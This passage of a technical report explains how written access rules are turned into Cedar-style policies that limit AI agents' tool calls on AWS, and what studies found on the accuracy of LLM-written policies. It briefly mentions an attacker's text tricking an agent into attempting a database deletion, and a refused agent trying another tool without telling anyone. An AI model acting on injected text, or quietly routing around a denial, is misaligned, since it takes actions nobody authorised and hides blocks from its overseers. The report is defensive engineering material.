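  AgentCore::Action::"get_market_price"::response{ eventResource: resource }
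};
```

Another of the five permits has its `unless` clause backwards. The agent should lose the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser. The printed rule permits trades `unless` there was contact in the last 15 minutes, so it allows trades only after the adviser has been away that long. At 20 minutes, it allows a trade that should fail. Replacing `permit` with `forbid` corrects it. The written rule would be harder to get backwards if it were phrased as a prohibition: "Block trades if the adviser has not interacted with the agent in the last 15 minutes."

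### "A or B and C"

AWS advises against writing plain-English rules in the form "Allow when A or B and C". It recommends using brackets to write either "(A or B) and C" or "A or (B and C)".

This is a simpler version of the finance managers' problem. Let A be the corporate network, B an approved invoice and C business hours. The intended rule is "(A or B) and C", and the policy with two permits is "A or (B and C)". Cedar evaluates `&&` before `||`, so a model that copies the conditions in order without adding brackets produces the wider policy.

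One of AWS's own model sentences has this form. It lets insurance agents update coverage when the type is "liability or collision and the policy is active". AWS means that the policy must be active in both cases:

```
// intended
(context.input.coverageType == "liability" ||
 context.input.coverageType == "collision") && context.input.policyActive

// without the brackets
context.input.coverageType == "liability" ||
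context.input.coverageType == "collision" && context.input.policyActive
```

Only the version without brackets allows an update to liability coverage under a lapsed policy. Few compliance manuals use brackets, but a writer can get the same effect by putting the condition that always applies first. AWS does this elsewhere in the same guide: "when the policy is active and the coverage type is liability or collision".

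### A missing or mistaken principal

AWS also gives "Allow processing refunds under $500" as an example of what not to write, because it leaves out who may process them. A literal translation leaves `principal` unconstrained and checks only `context.input.amount < 500`, so a marketing agent that uses the same gateway could refund $100. "Allow refund-agent to process refunds under $500" leads to a rule that also checks the username in the caller's token.

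Leaving out the principal has the opposite effect in a prohibition, making the policy too narrow. If the translation of "Deny junior underwriters from approving decisions" omits "junior underwriters", the policy blocks directors too.

Naming a group in a rule may not be enough to get a correct policy. AWS tells customers to list any custom claims in the prompt if they want the translator to use them. Suppose a rule covers the data-science team and the company's tokens record teams under a claim called `department`. If the model writes a permit that checks `team` instead, the permit would match nobody.

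A sentence can also name a role when the writer has a relationship in mind. In "The account manager may view the client's file", the writer probably means the manager of that particular client. The two readings need different conditions:

```
// any account manager, any client
when { principal.role == "account-manager" }

// only this client's manager
when { resource.accountManager == principal }
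```

If Ana and Ben are both account managers, the role test lets Ana open the files of Ben's clients. The rule "An account manager may view only the files of clients assigned to them" would have prevented this.

Zhou and colleagues treat a role test and a match with an identity field as separate types of condition. In their accounts department example, one person may be both a clerk and an approver. If the company wants nobody to approve an invoice that they created, the policy has to compare the approver with the invoice's creator rather than only check roles. A rule that lets approvers approve invoices would let that person approve their own, while a rule that forbids clerks to approve invoices would also stop them from approving anyone else's.

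In AgentCore, the request may not include the relationship, because the resource is the gateway and the model supplies the arguments. AWS's guide to temporal policies describes a pattern that permits a transfer only to an account returned by an earlier lookup. The same pattern could restrict Ana's agent to clients returned by a tool that lists only her own clients.

The pattern works only if it compares the right fields. In the private bank, the portfolio in a trade must be one that the client's profile lookup returned. The rule AWS published compares the profile ID in the lookup with the one in the trade, but the agent supplies both, so it could look up one client's profile, reuse that profile ID and trade in another client's portfolio. The rule should instead compare the portfolio ID in the lookup's output with the one in the trade.

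### Thresholds, units and windows

"More than three" and "at least three" differ by one action, and AWS says that action is usually the one the rule is meant to stop. The difference is easy to get wrong in Dogwood because a count includes the call awaiting a decision, as AWS explains.

Suppose the owner writes "Block a refund if there have been at least three in the past hour", meaning three earlier refunds. The model translates "at least three" as `n >= 3`, but n includes the refund being requested, so the engine blocks the third refund. The owner wanted `n > 3`, which blocks the fourth. "Allow three refunds in any hour and block the fourth" is clearer and also gives the owner a test case.

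Limits on money have the same problem. AWS's guide includes a budget rule, `total >= 3000`, that blocks transfers once the total reaches 3,000 dollars. If each transfer is 1,000 dollars, the third is blocked. It would go through under a rule that blocks only transfers that would take the total above 3,000 dollars.

An error in the unit is much larger, and the compiler can't catch it because AWS's schema records no units. For the retail bank's refund limit of 2,500 dollars, there are four possibilities:

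| Number in the policy | Unit the tool uses | Largest refund |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | dollars | $2,500 |
| 2,500 | cents | $25 |
| 250,000 | cents | $2,500 |
| 250,000 | dollars | $250,000 |

A refund of 3,000 dollars reveals the error in the last row, and a refund of 30 dollars reveals the error in the second row. Confusing the units has the opposite effect on a minimum. If a permit gives a discount on orders of at least 50 dollars and the tool counts in cents, a minimum of 50 allows the discount on orders worth 50 cents. The owner can prevent both errors by writing "at most 250,000 cents ($2,500)" in the rule and, if possible, naming the tool's argument `amount_cents`.

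Some rules set a limit without giving a number, such as AWS's examples "when the amount is reasonable" and "recently". A model that translates these has to invent the number, and the owner has nothing to compare it with. AWS suggests writing "less than $10,000" and "within the past 30 minutes" instead.

Dogwood applies a "per day" limit over a moving 24-hour window instead of a calendar day. If the limit is three transfers a day and the agent makes three on Monday evening, Dogwood blocks a transfer at 9:00 on Tuesday, although a limit that resets at midnight would allow it. The moving window can make this policy too narrow but not too wide, because any schedule of transfers that satisfies it also satisfies the midnight limit. AWS advises owners to say so if a rule resets on the calendar, because it will need a different control. According to InfoQ, Dogwood's developers plan to add windows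 tied to clock time. Weekly limits aren't possible for now because a window can't exceed 24 hours.

### What a limit counts

"No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three on one account. AWS points out that Dogwood can express both and that the sentence chooses neither. The code differs by one line:

```
// refunds on the account in this call
AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
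  eventResource: resource,
  input.account: context.input.account
}

// all refunds in the session
AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund"::request{
  eventResource: resource
}
```

Suppose the limit is three refunds an hour and the agent has already made three on account A. The version without the account line refuses a refund on account B, which is too narrow if the owner wanted a limit for each account. The version with that line allows the refund, which is too wide if the owner wanted to limit the caller, since an agent could make three refunds an hour on each of a hundred accounts.

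"Per account" also covers less than it seems to. According to AWS's walkthrough, AgentCore identifies a session by its ID together with the user's identity, so users never share a history. With a limit of three refunds per account per hour, three employees using the agent could each get three refunds on the same account, for a total of nine. An owner who wants three in total needs to write "across all users" and enforce the limit in the refund system.

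Counting approvals raises a similar problem. A rule that requires approval from two supervisors might become a condition that at least two approvals exist. AWS warns that `count` counts events, not different people, so one supervisor who approves twice would satisfy the condition.

The count must also refer to the right tool. In the walkthrough's printed version, the private bank's 60,000-dollar limit adds up amounts from price lookups instead of trades, so trades of any size add nothing to the total.

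A more difficult choice is whether to count attempts or completed actions. The retail bank from the previous section blocks a transfer if the total transferred in the past 12 hours would exceed 50,000 dollars. This is AWS's translation, with the `eventResource` line that its guide requires:

```
forbid (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer", resource)  // transfers only
when temporal {
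  exists (total: Long). (  // the running total
    (sum a for (a: Long), (t: Timepoint). where (  // add up the amounts
      formerly within 12h (
        AgentCore::Action::"initiate_transfer"::request{  // each attempt
          eventResource: resource,  // same gateway
          input.amount: a
        } && tp(t)
      )
    )) == total && total > 50000  // the cap
  )
};
```

The rule adds up the amounts of all transfer requests in the last 12 hours, including the current one. If the total exceeds 50,000, the engine blocks the call.

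The bank's sentence says "transferred", which suggests money that has moved. A model could reasonably translate that by replacing `request` with `response`, so that the rule adds up completed transfers. Here is how the two versions handle the same calls:

| Calls | Adding up `request` | Adding up `response` |
|---|---|---|
| Three transfers of $20,000, sent together | The third fails, and $40,000 moves | All three pass, and $60,000 moves |
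| The same three, one after another | The third fails, and $40,000 moves | All three pass, and $60,000 moves |
| A $45,000 transfer that fails for lack of funds, then one of $10,000 | The $10,000 transfer fails, and nothing moves | The $10,000 transfer passes |

With `response`, transfers that run in parallel get past the cap because none has finished when the engine decides on the others. InfoQ describes this problem with three transfers of 2,000 dollars and a cap of 5,000. The cap also fails when the transfers run one at a time, because the current transfer has no response yet and the total at the third request is only 40,000.

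With `request`, a failed transfer still counts toward the cap, so neither version limits exactly how much money moves. AWS calls `request` the safer reading for a cap, which is fair if moving too much money is worse than refusing a legitimate transfer. It recommends that owners state in the document which transfers count, for example with "Count every transfer the agent attempts, including those that fail."

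The word "attempts" in the bank's limit of three refund attempts an hour on each account makes clear that the limit applies to `request` events. Without it, a model might count `response` events instead. An agent stuck in a loop could then retry a failing refund all day, because a refund that fails never produces a response. Counting attempts stops the loop, but after three failures it also blocks a fourth try that would have worked.

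When a rule requires an earlier step, the policy should usually count only completed actions. If a transfer needed only a `request` for an identity check, a caller who failed the check could still move money. AWS suggests writing "after a transfer succeeds" instead of "after a transfer", and the same wording works for identity checks.

A rule that sets a waiting period also has to check for completed actions, but for a different reason. Suppose the rule is "Wait one minute between transfers". If the `forbid` matches any transfer `request` in the last minute, it also matches the one awaiting a decision, so the engine blocks every transfer. Matching a `response` instead avoids this, though two transfers sent together would both pass.

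### Rules that drop out

A set of policies can be wrong even when each policy in it is a correct translation. Suppose a bank's document permits wire transfers up to 10,000 dollars, and the next paragraph bans them at weekends and on US federal holidays. Dogwood can't express the ban, so the pipeline sets it aside but still turns the permission into a valid `permit`. If the bank loads the finished policies, its agent can wire 9,000 dollars on a Saturday.

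The policy should have no permit for wire transfers until another system enforces the ban. It would help to write the rule as one sentence, such as "The agent may make wire transfers up to $10,000, on business days only." The pipeline might then set aside the whole sentence, which would block all wire transfers, and the bank would soon notice. But the pipeline also splits compound sentences, so wording alone can't guarantee that the rule stays whole. For each prohibition in the rejected list, the owner should find the permits for the same tool and withhold them.

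A prohibition can also fail to apply after the bank has loaded it, because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error. AWS's *Verification Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* (2023) includes a theorem that no rule will cause a type error if the policies are valid under the schema and the request and its data match the schema. Cedar can still skip a valid `forbid` if the application supplies data that doesn't match the schema.

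A document can also state a prohibition but omit the permission it limits. "A refund of more than $500 requires a supervisor's approval" sounds as though smaller refunds need no approval. AWS translates it as a `forbid` on refunds above $500, with an `unless` clause for charges that a supervisor has recently approved. If this is the only rule about refunds, the agent can't refund even $20, because AWS's engine allows nothing without a `permit`. The document needs another sentence, such as "The agent may issue refunds of up to $500 without approval, and larger ones with it", and the engine needs a matching `permit`.

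Adding a permit to go with a `forbid` can do more damage than leaving it out. AWS's guide repeatedly tells authors to pair the two, and the quickest permit to write allows all refunds. But the retail bank already has a permit that allows refunds of up to 2,500 dollars during business hours. An unconditional permit next to it would make those limits ineffective, and the agent could refund 400 dollars at midnight. Before adding a permit, the owner should check whether the tool already has one and whether its conditions already block what the rules prohibit.

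### Why excess access draws no complaints

Wrongly blocked calls are easier to find than wrongly allowed ones. Every blocked call produces an `error` event, so an administrator can list those calls and check which ones the policy should have allowed. Wrongly allowed calls can't be listed this way, because a payment the policy should have blocked produces the same kind of record as one it should have allowed.

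Users also have more reason to report a policy that is too narrow than one that is too wide. If the finance policy wrongly requires approval on the corporate network, the first manager who tries to pay an unapproved invoice from the office is refused and probably calls the help desk. If the policy wrongly allows payments at night, a manager who pays an invoice at 22:00 is best placed to notice the error but benefits from it, and so has little reason to report it.

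Complaints don't reveal all missing access either. A year-end task may not be refused for months, and an agent that is refused may try another tool instead of telling anyone. A refusal can also affect other calls. One pattern in AWS's guide forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup. If the policy for lookups is too narrow, customers will complain about transfers, and the administrator may start by checking the wrong rule.

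Over time this imbalance is likely to make policies wider. Each complaint gives an administrator a reason to add a permit or relax a condition, and nobody complains if the change allows too much. Requests to tighten a rule come mostly from auditors or after an incident. To find excess access sooner, an owner has to try calls that should fail, such as a midnight payment from the office network on an unapproved invoice.

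## How often generated policies are right

Given a written rule and a schema, two leading language models wrote a fully correct Cedar policy about a third of the time. Zhou and colleagues published this result in September 2026. They gave each model 375 test scenarios and one attempt at each, with no error messages and no second try:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Fully correct | Single checks passed |
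|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 45.1% | 2.7% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 99.2% | 46.9% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before training | 79.7% | 28.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 99.7% | 48.0% | 80.8% |

The Qwen models have 9 and 27 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on an organisation's own hardware. Zhou and colleagues trained them on CedarInstruct, a dataset they built for the purpose, and also took the 375 test scenarios from it.

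A compiler would have accepted every policy that Opus 5 wrote, although 260 of the 375 were wrong.

### How the study decides what is correct

Each scenario has a plan, a list of checks on the finished policy. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, runs each check over all possible requests. Most checks set a ceiling or a floor on what the policy allows for one kind of request. The rest are liveness checks, which require the policy to allow at least one request from a given set, so that it can't block a whole task.

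The plan for the finance managers' rule has five checks. The faulty policy from the previous section, which puts the network exception in a separate permit, passes four of them:

| Check | What it requires | Faulty policy |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | In business hours and off the network, finance managers can pay approved invoices | pass |
| Floor | In business hours and on the network, finance managers can pay any invoice | pass |
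| Ceiling | Only finance managers can pay, and off the network only approved invoices | pass |
| Ceiling | Nobody can pay outside business hours | fail |
| Liveness | At least one legitimate payment goes through | pass |

A policy can therefore pass 80% of single checks and still allow payments at midnight. A policy that let anybody pay anything would pass three of the five checks, because floors and liveness checks can't detect excess access.

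The median plan in CedarInstruct has seven checks. If a model passed each check 70% of the time and its failures were independent, it would pass all seven 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08). Astra and Opus 5 passed whole plans about four times as often because their failures were concentrated in some policies, while others had none. Opus 5 passed more individual checks than Astra but passed every check in fewer plans. The whole plan is the better measure for an owner, since a policy that fails even one ceiling check is too wide.

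A language model also wrote the plans, so some may be wrong. Zhou and colleagues started from structured specifications, which GPT-5.5 turned into ordinary English. They used AutoCedar, the policy-writing system from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues' *AUTOCEDAR* (2026), to derive a schema, a plan and a reference policy from the English text. They kept a scenario only if the reference policy passed the plan, which shows that a policy can satisfy the plan. They reviewed a sample to check whether the plans matched their requirements.

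Some "wrong" answers may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous rule. Zhou and colleagues wrote the longer version of the finance rule only for publication, without changing the schema or reference policies, so the wording in the dataset was presumably less clear. GPT-5.5 got 38.1% of the test policies fully correct, more than Astra or Opus 5, even though only 82.9% of its policies were valid. Zhou and colleagues exclude it from their comparison because it helped build the data. Its score is consistent with the plans favouring GPT-5.5's way of reading a rule, but doesn't prove that they do. The trained Qwen models may have learned the same way of reading, so their lead over Astra and Opus 5 probably overstates how much better they understand rules.

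### More often too wide than too narrow

All four models that Zhou and colleagues compared failed ceilings more often than the other checks:

| Model | Ceiling checks failed (too wide) | Floor and liveness checks failed (too narrow) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.7% | 20.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 25.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after training | 23.2% | 14.8% |

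These figures are shares of checks, and one policy can fail both kinds. Opus 5 has the largest imbalance, failing ceiling checks at more than three times the rate of the other kind. Its policies would seem to work well in a trial that tested only whether the agent could do its job.

### Training on counterexamples

Most of the Qwen models' improvement came from ordinary training on examples. Zhou and colleagues trained the models on 4,386 requirements, each paired with a policy that had passed its plan. After this training, 42.9% of the 9-billion-parameter model's policies were fully correct, up from 2.7%. Another pass through the same examples brought no further improvement.

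They then used reinforcement learning on 1,039 other scenarios. The model writes a group of eight policies for each requirement, and each policy scores 1 if it passes the whole plan and 0 otherwise. Training makes the policies that beat the group's average more likely. If all eight fail, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that group. With pass-or-fail scoring, all eight failed in 38.6% of the smaller model's groups.

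The most successful of six training methods, RAISE-OC, uses the solver's findings to learn from these groups:

1. It selects up to four of the checks that the eight policies failed most often.
2. For each check, it adds a hint to the original prompt. The hint describes the broken requirement and, where possible, gives a counterexample, which is a specific request that a policy decided wrongly. For the finance rule, this could be a payment from the corporate network outside business hours.
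3. The model writes eight new policies, divided among the hinted prompts, and the solver checks each against the whole plan.
4. Training makes the successful policies more likely in response to the original prompt, without the hint.

The last step needs a correction, because the model wrote these policies with help that it won't have in use. RAISE-OC gives each token the weight

ρ = p(token | requirement) / p(token | requirement, hint)

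where each probability also depends on the tokens already written. If the model would hardly ever have written a token without the hint, ρ is close to zero and the token has little influence.

This raised the smaller model from 42.9% to 46.9%, or 15 more scenarios out of 375. The larger model rose from 46.4% to 48.0%, only six more scenarios. Zhou and colleagues trained each version once, so a difference of six scenarios could be due to chance. None of the other five methods raised either model's score by more than 0.8 percentage points.

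Counterexamples helped much more when the model received them while writing a policy. After the first training stage, the smaller model got 42.9% of policies right. One round of repair with failed checks and counterexamples raised that to 64.0%, while telling the model only that its policy had failed raised it to 45.3%. The best version of the larger model reached 80.8% after two rounds of repair, so about a fifth of its policies were still wrong. This kind of repair also needs a plan for every new rule.

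### Results on other sets of rules

Zhou and colleagues also tested the Qwen models on CedarBench, a separate set of 221 tasks. Some are variations on Cedar's official examples, and others are handwritten cases such as emergency access and delegation. After RAISE-OC training, the smaller model got 43.4% of the tasks fully correct and the larger one 52.5%. Neither Astra nor Opus 5 was tested on CedarBench.

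On CedarBench, only 69% of the larger model's policies were valid, but about three-quarters of the valid ones were correct. On CedarInstruct, nearly all of its policies were valid, but fewer than half were correct.

GPT-5.5's scores differ even more. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues found that it passed 85% of the 100 CedarBench tasks on its first attempt, compared with 38% of the CedarInstruct scenarios. The two experiments used different prompts and reasoning settings, but both gave the model a schema and a description of the rules.

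A third test imitated a single organisation with one schema and six actions, such as reading, sharing and approving documents. The smaller model, which had scored 42.9% on the main test after the first training stage, solved 7.8% of this organisation's 256 test cases. After training on 1,024 of the organisation's other cases, it solved 94.9%. The test cases combined familiar kinds of rules in new ways. An organisation with a stable schema might get similar results, but it would first need about a thousand requirements with verified policies.

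### When direct generation produces no policy

Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested LLM-generated policies in Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent. They compared two methods on 372 sentences from ACRE, a collection of access rules from requirements documents. Both methods used the same model, which they identify only as Claude.

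The direct method used one prompt that asked for a Rego policy. The pipeline first recorded the rule in six fields: decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. It then wrote the code and corrected it in up to three rounds.

| | Direct prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 372 | 372 |
| Produced a policy | 77 | 206 |
| Fully correct | 57 | 187 |
| Share of all sentences | 15.3% | 50.3% |

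The direct prompt scored below one in six mainly because it produced no policy for 295 sentences, which is a safer failure than producing a wrong one. It did produce policies for 77 sentences, and 74% of those were fully correct. The pipeline got 91% right on the same 77 sentences, so it did write better policies, but much of its overall lead came from producing policies for more sentences.

"Fully correct" is a weaker standard here than in the Cedar study. A policy has to compile, pass a style checker and give the expected result on automatically generated tests of allowed and denied requests. The pipeline derives both the policy and its tests from the same form, so a mistake in the form can affect both. If the test of an allowed request lacks a value that the policy checks for, the pipeline adds it, so a policy with an unnecessary condition could still pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge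 that their measure doesn't establish that a policy matches its intended meaning.

They also examined three kinds of security rule among the 77 sentences, but the samples are tiny:

| What the policy needs | Rules | Direct prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An active rule that denies the action | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| A check that the record belongs to the user | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| A check of a status such as "pending" | 9 | 5 | 9 |

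For the eight prohibitions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 76% for the direct prompt and 47% to almost 100% for the pipeline. The intervals overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller than it looks. The perfect scores on ownership and status are unsurprising because the pipeline searches each sentence for phrases such as "their own" and sends the policy back if the matching condition is missing. A rule that expressed ownership in other words might not trigger that check.

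A policy without an ownership check could let a patient who is allowed to read "their own" records read everyone's. In the faulty prohibitions, the model often set access to "denied" by default instead of writing an active prohibition. Such a policy blocks the action on its own, but it may not override a permission granted elsewhere.

### An older result of 93.7%

The AutoCedar paper quotes much higher figures from an earlier study, *Exploring Large Language Models for Access Control Policy Synthesis and Summarization* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, October 2025): 45.8% for ordinary models and 93.7% for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The models in that study are now old.

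The experiment used 580 AWS access policies, made by varying 41 originals from AWS user forums. A model described each policy in English, following instructions to include everything needed to rebuild it. The same model then rebuilt the policy from the description alone, and a solver tested whether the two versions allowed exactly the same requests.

The two figures are the best results in each group, not averages. Ordinary models ranged from 15.4% to 45.8%. The paper gives a range of 86.4% to 93.7% for reasoning models, but its detailed results for them include scores as low as 36.0%. Grok 3 scored highest, and Vatsa and colleagues single out Claude for rebuilding policies poorly.

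Rebuilding a policy from a model's own description of it is easier than translating a compliance manual. The description comes from a finished policy, so every condition has a definite value and someone has already decided what each exception covers. The model can include each wildcard and identifier in the description, then copy them back into the code. Because the same model writes and reads the description, it is also likely to interpret the wording consistently.

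Another part of the experiment suggests that the models rebuilt policies without being able to predict reliably which requests those policies would allow. For each policy, Vatsa and colleagues asked the models about 20 requests, half of which the policy allowed. The reasoning models answered only 59% to 68% correctly, when guessing would have given 50%.

### Why the scores differ so much

The studies gave the models different information and marked the results in different ways:

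| Test | Source of the rule | Schema given? | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CedarInstruct, Astra and Opus 5 | Text by GPT-5.5 from a specification | yes | passes every check in the plan | 31–34% |
| AutoCedar's reference set, direct generation | Text by a language model from a specification | yes | allows exactly the same requests as a reference policy | 66% |
| Rego, direct prompt | Requirements documents | no | compiles and passes a style checker and generated tests | 15% |
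| NGAC, direct prompt | Requirements documents | no | human marking finds at most minor problems | 90% |
| Round trip, best reasoning model | The model's own description of a policy | not applicable | allows exactly the same requests as the original | 94% |

The Rego and NGAC tests both used sentences from ACRE, but direct prompting scored 15% in the Rego test and 90% in the NGAC test. The tests used different models, policy languages and marking criteria. Habib and colleagues accepted NGAC rules with minor problems, while in the Rego study, every missing policy counted as a failure.

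Written rules can also leave out information needed for a correct policy. *Reparo* (Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generated policies for 228 real software projects from their code, comments and documentation. In one project, a bookstore, the documentation lets publishers view their own books but doesn't define "own". The code records the publisher's username as the book's owner, which supplies the definition.

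In a smaller experiment on 12 Cedar projects, policies based on all these sources gave the expected answer to 91.9% of test requests, compared with 57.9% for policies based only on documentation. The test requests came from all the sources, so policies based on only one were bound to do worse. But a model that writes policies from a compliance manual has much the same disadvantage, since it also works from a single source.

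*Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) covers a simpler task, turning help-desk requests into specific policy changes. Accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 96.9% across models, and only the most capable models reliably handled abstract requests.

A model given a schema has less to guess because it doesn't have to invent names or decide how to represent relationships. In the AutoCedar experiments, when GPT-6-Luna had to write its own schema, it could express and correctly decide only 109 of 316 requests. An agent gateway already has a schema for its tools, so tests that supply a schema are closer to writing an agent policy.

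Accuracy looks highest in studies that score individual requests. In the main Reparo experiment, Cedar policies gave the expected answer to 82.0% to 86.5% of test requests. Policies in OpenFGA, a language based on relationships such as ownership, did so for 98.2% to 99.6%. Mostofa and colleagues attribute the gap to complexity. More than a third of the Cedar tests depended on six or more conditions, while 82% of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one.

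These scores are weak evidence of how many policies were entirely correct. A set of tests from one model covered only 56% to 70% of the Cedar rules, and errors in untested rules don't lower the score. A language model also wrote the expected answers, and reviewers judged 93% of a sample of the Cedar tests correct.

The faulty finance policy shows how much depends on the measure:

| Measure | Result for the same faulty policy |
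|---|---|
| Valid Cedar | pass |
| Single checks in the plan | 4 of 5 |
| Decisions for a finance manager, using all eight combinations of conditions | 6 of 8 |
| Whole plan | fail |
| Same permit set as the correct policy | no |

The last two rows matter most to an owner deciding whether to use a draft without reviewing it. On those measures, direct generation from a written rule scored 31% to 66% in the Cedar tests that used specially written rules and a schema, and GPT-5.5 reached 85% on part of CedarBench.

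### Models and rules without a test

None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Newer models may well do better, but Astra's results show that a model can make almost no syntax errors in Cedar and still get most policies wrong.

The results also don't cover the rules that make Dogwood different from Cedar. CedarInstruct excludes requirements that depend on past events or running totals, such as an identity check in the last 15 minutes or a $50,000 cap on transfers. It also reduces times to yes-or-no values, such as whether it is business hours, so a model never has to determine that 17:30 is outside those hours.

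AWS doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for AgentCore's authoring feature or Greenlight, and none of these studies tested either product. It is unclear whether any other vendor has published figures for its own authoring service. An organisation that wants a figure for its own rules would have to write reference policies for a sample of those rules and compare the service's drafts with the reference policies.

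## Choosing which AWS permissions to start from: granted, used or required by the code

An organisation that already runs on AWS can start from the IAM permissions behind the agent's tools, which are more exact than a written document. For each role, it can choose from three sets of permissions: the operations the role may perform, those it has performed, and those its code needs. These sets rarely match, and the choice determines whether the derived policy is more likely to be too wide or too narrow.

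Suppose a retailer has a maintenance agent that looks after servers on EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual machines. Its tools start and stop servers and back up their disks as snapshots. Once a year, on 31 December, the agent copies the accounting server's snapshot to a second region for the auditors. In October the owner examines the agent's role, its code and the last 90 days of logs:

| Operation | Granted | Used in 90 days | Required by the code |
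|---|---|---|---|
| `ec2:DescribeInstances` | yes | yes | yes |
| `ec2:StartInstances` | yes | yes | yes |
| `ec2:StopInstances` | yes | yes | yes |
| `ec2:CreateSnapshot` | yes | yes | yes |
| `ec2:CopySnapshot` | yes | no | yes |
| `ec2:DeleteSnapshot` | yes | no | no |
| `ec2:ModifyInstanceAttribute` | yes | no | no |
| `ec2:TerminateInstances` | yes | no | no |
| Total | 8 | 4 | 5 |

If the owner wants the agent to do exactly what its code does, the correct policy allows five operations. A policy based on the grants allows three more, two of which would let the agent destroy servers and backups. A policy based on the logs leaves out one of the five, and probably nobody will notice until the copy fails on 31 December. A policy based on the code is correct here only because the example assumes that the owner has found every call in the code.

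### What a role can really do

The eight in the first column comes from combining three policies. The role's main policy lists seven of the eight operations, all except `ec2:TerminateInstances`. A second policy adds that one and `ec2:RunInstances`, which creates new servers. The role's permissions boundary, a policy that grants nothing and only sets a maximum, leaves out `ec2:RunInstances`, so the role cannot use it. An owner who read only the main policy would count seven operations, and one who missed only the boundary would count nine.

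According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, policies that grant access add up, whereas a request has to satisfy every policy that sets a limit. Six types can apply to a role:

| Policy type | Where it sits | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | on the role | grants access |
| Resource policy | on a resource, such as a storage bucket | grants access to that resource |
| Permissions boundary | on the role | limits the role |
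| Service control policy | on the organisation's accounts | limits the identities in an account |
| Resource control policy | on the organisation's accounts | limits access to an account's resources |
| Session policy | on one use of the role | limits that session |

Any of them can also contain an explicit deny. For most requests within one account, the effective permissions E are therefore

E = ((G ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ L ∩ O) \ D

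where ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common. G is everything the identity policies grant, and R is everything that resource policies grant to the role. B, L and O are the limits from the boundary, the session policy and the organisation. D is everything that an explicit deny covers. If a role has no boundary or session policy, that term sets no limit.

The formula has exceptions. A resource policy can grant access to one session of a role instead of the role itself, and that grant works even if the boundary and the session policy don't allow the operation (AWS, 2025). Only an explicit deny or an organisation-level limit blocks it. Encryption keys are another exception, because the key's own policy must also allow access.

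An owner who misses a limit will overestimate what the role can do, which does no harm until someone removes the limit. Missing a resource policy will lead them to underestimate it. The organisation's limits are the easiest to miss, because someone who works in a single account may not have permission to read them. AWS advises asking the organisation's administrator.

Grants can also change without the owner doing anything. Many roles use managed policies, which AWS writes and updates. In December 2021, AWS updated a managed policy that its support staff use and mistakenly added permission to read stored files (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, *Permissions on the Loose*, 2026). A wildcard such as `ec2:*` also covers any operation that AWS later adds to the service.

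Even a correct list of effective permissions is a poor guide to what the work needs. Yeboah-Duako and Datta compared the permissions granted with those the code required in 789 open-source applications that run on Lambda. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Wildcards raise the average number granted far above the median, and the paper reports that average as 419 per application in its introduction and 683 in its results.

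Part of the excess arises because functions share a policy. In 88.6% of the applications, one policy covered every function. In one task-management application, five functions shared six permissions on a database table, though each needed only one of them. The function that lists tasks could therefore also delete tasks. An agent whose tools all run under one role has the same problem.

These figures probably exaggerate the excess somewhat. The researchers' tool misses calls that go through other companies' libraries, so it can undercount what an application needs. When they ran several applications with the reduced permissions, one function broke for this reason. The applications also came from public GitHub projects, which may have looser permissions than a company's production systems.

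### What the role has used

IAM Access Analyzer, an AWS service for examining permissions, can draft a policy from a role's past activity. It reads CloudTrail, the service that logs calls to AWS. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes the procedure:

1. The owner chooses a role, a CloudTrail log and a period of up to 90 days.
2. Access Analyzer identifies the services and actions that the role used in that period and drafts a policy.
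3. The owner adds missing actions, fills in the resources and saves the result.
4. The owner attaches the new policy to the role and removes the old one.

The removal is essential. Identity policies add up, so the new policy takes nothing away while the old one is still attached.

For EC2, the draft names individual actions, so the maintenance role's draft would list the four in the table. AWS extended this level of detail to over 200 services in November 2023 (AWS, *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage*, 2023). For other services, the draft shows only that the role used the service, and the owner has to choose the actions. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation services* lists the services with full detail, and AWS (2025) added the same information to its machine-readable reference files.

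Owners who choose actions by hand can easily bring back the excess access they wanted to remove. The walkthrough in AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* suggests editing the policy to allow `ec2:*` and `s3:*` on every resource. On the maintenance role, that edit would restore the permission to terminate servers and allow every other EC2 operation.

The draft also leaves out actions for data events, such as reading and writing files in S3 (AWS's file storage service), and more logging can't fill this gap. The gap is serious for agents because many of their tools do little except read and write data. CloudTrail also treats running a Lambda function as a data event, so a draft for the AgentCore gateway's execution role might mention Lambda but omit `lambda:InvokeFunction`, the permission that lets the gateway run the refund tool.

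CloudTrail also doesn't track `iam:PassRole`, the permission to hand a role to an AWS service. If a tool starts a server that needs its own role, the owner has to add this permission by hand.

A policy drafted from logs can also allow too much, because Access Analyzer reviews all CloudTrail events, including calls that IAM denied. If an attacker's text tricks the maintenance agent into trying to delete a database, the draft may include the delete operation even though IAM refused the call. The owner should look up each unexpected action in CloudTrail and check whether the call succeeded and who wanted it.

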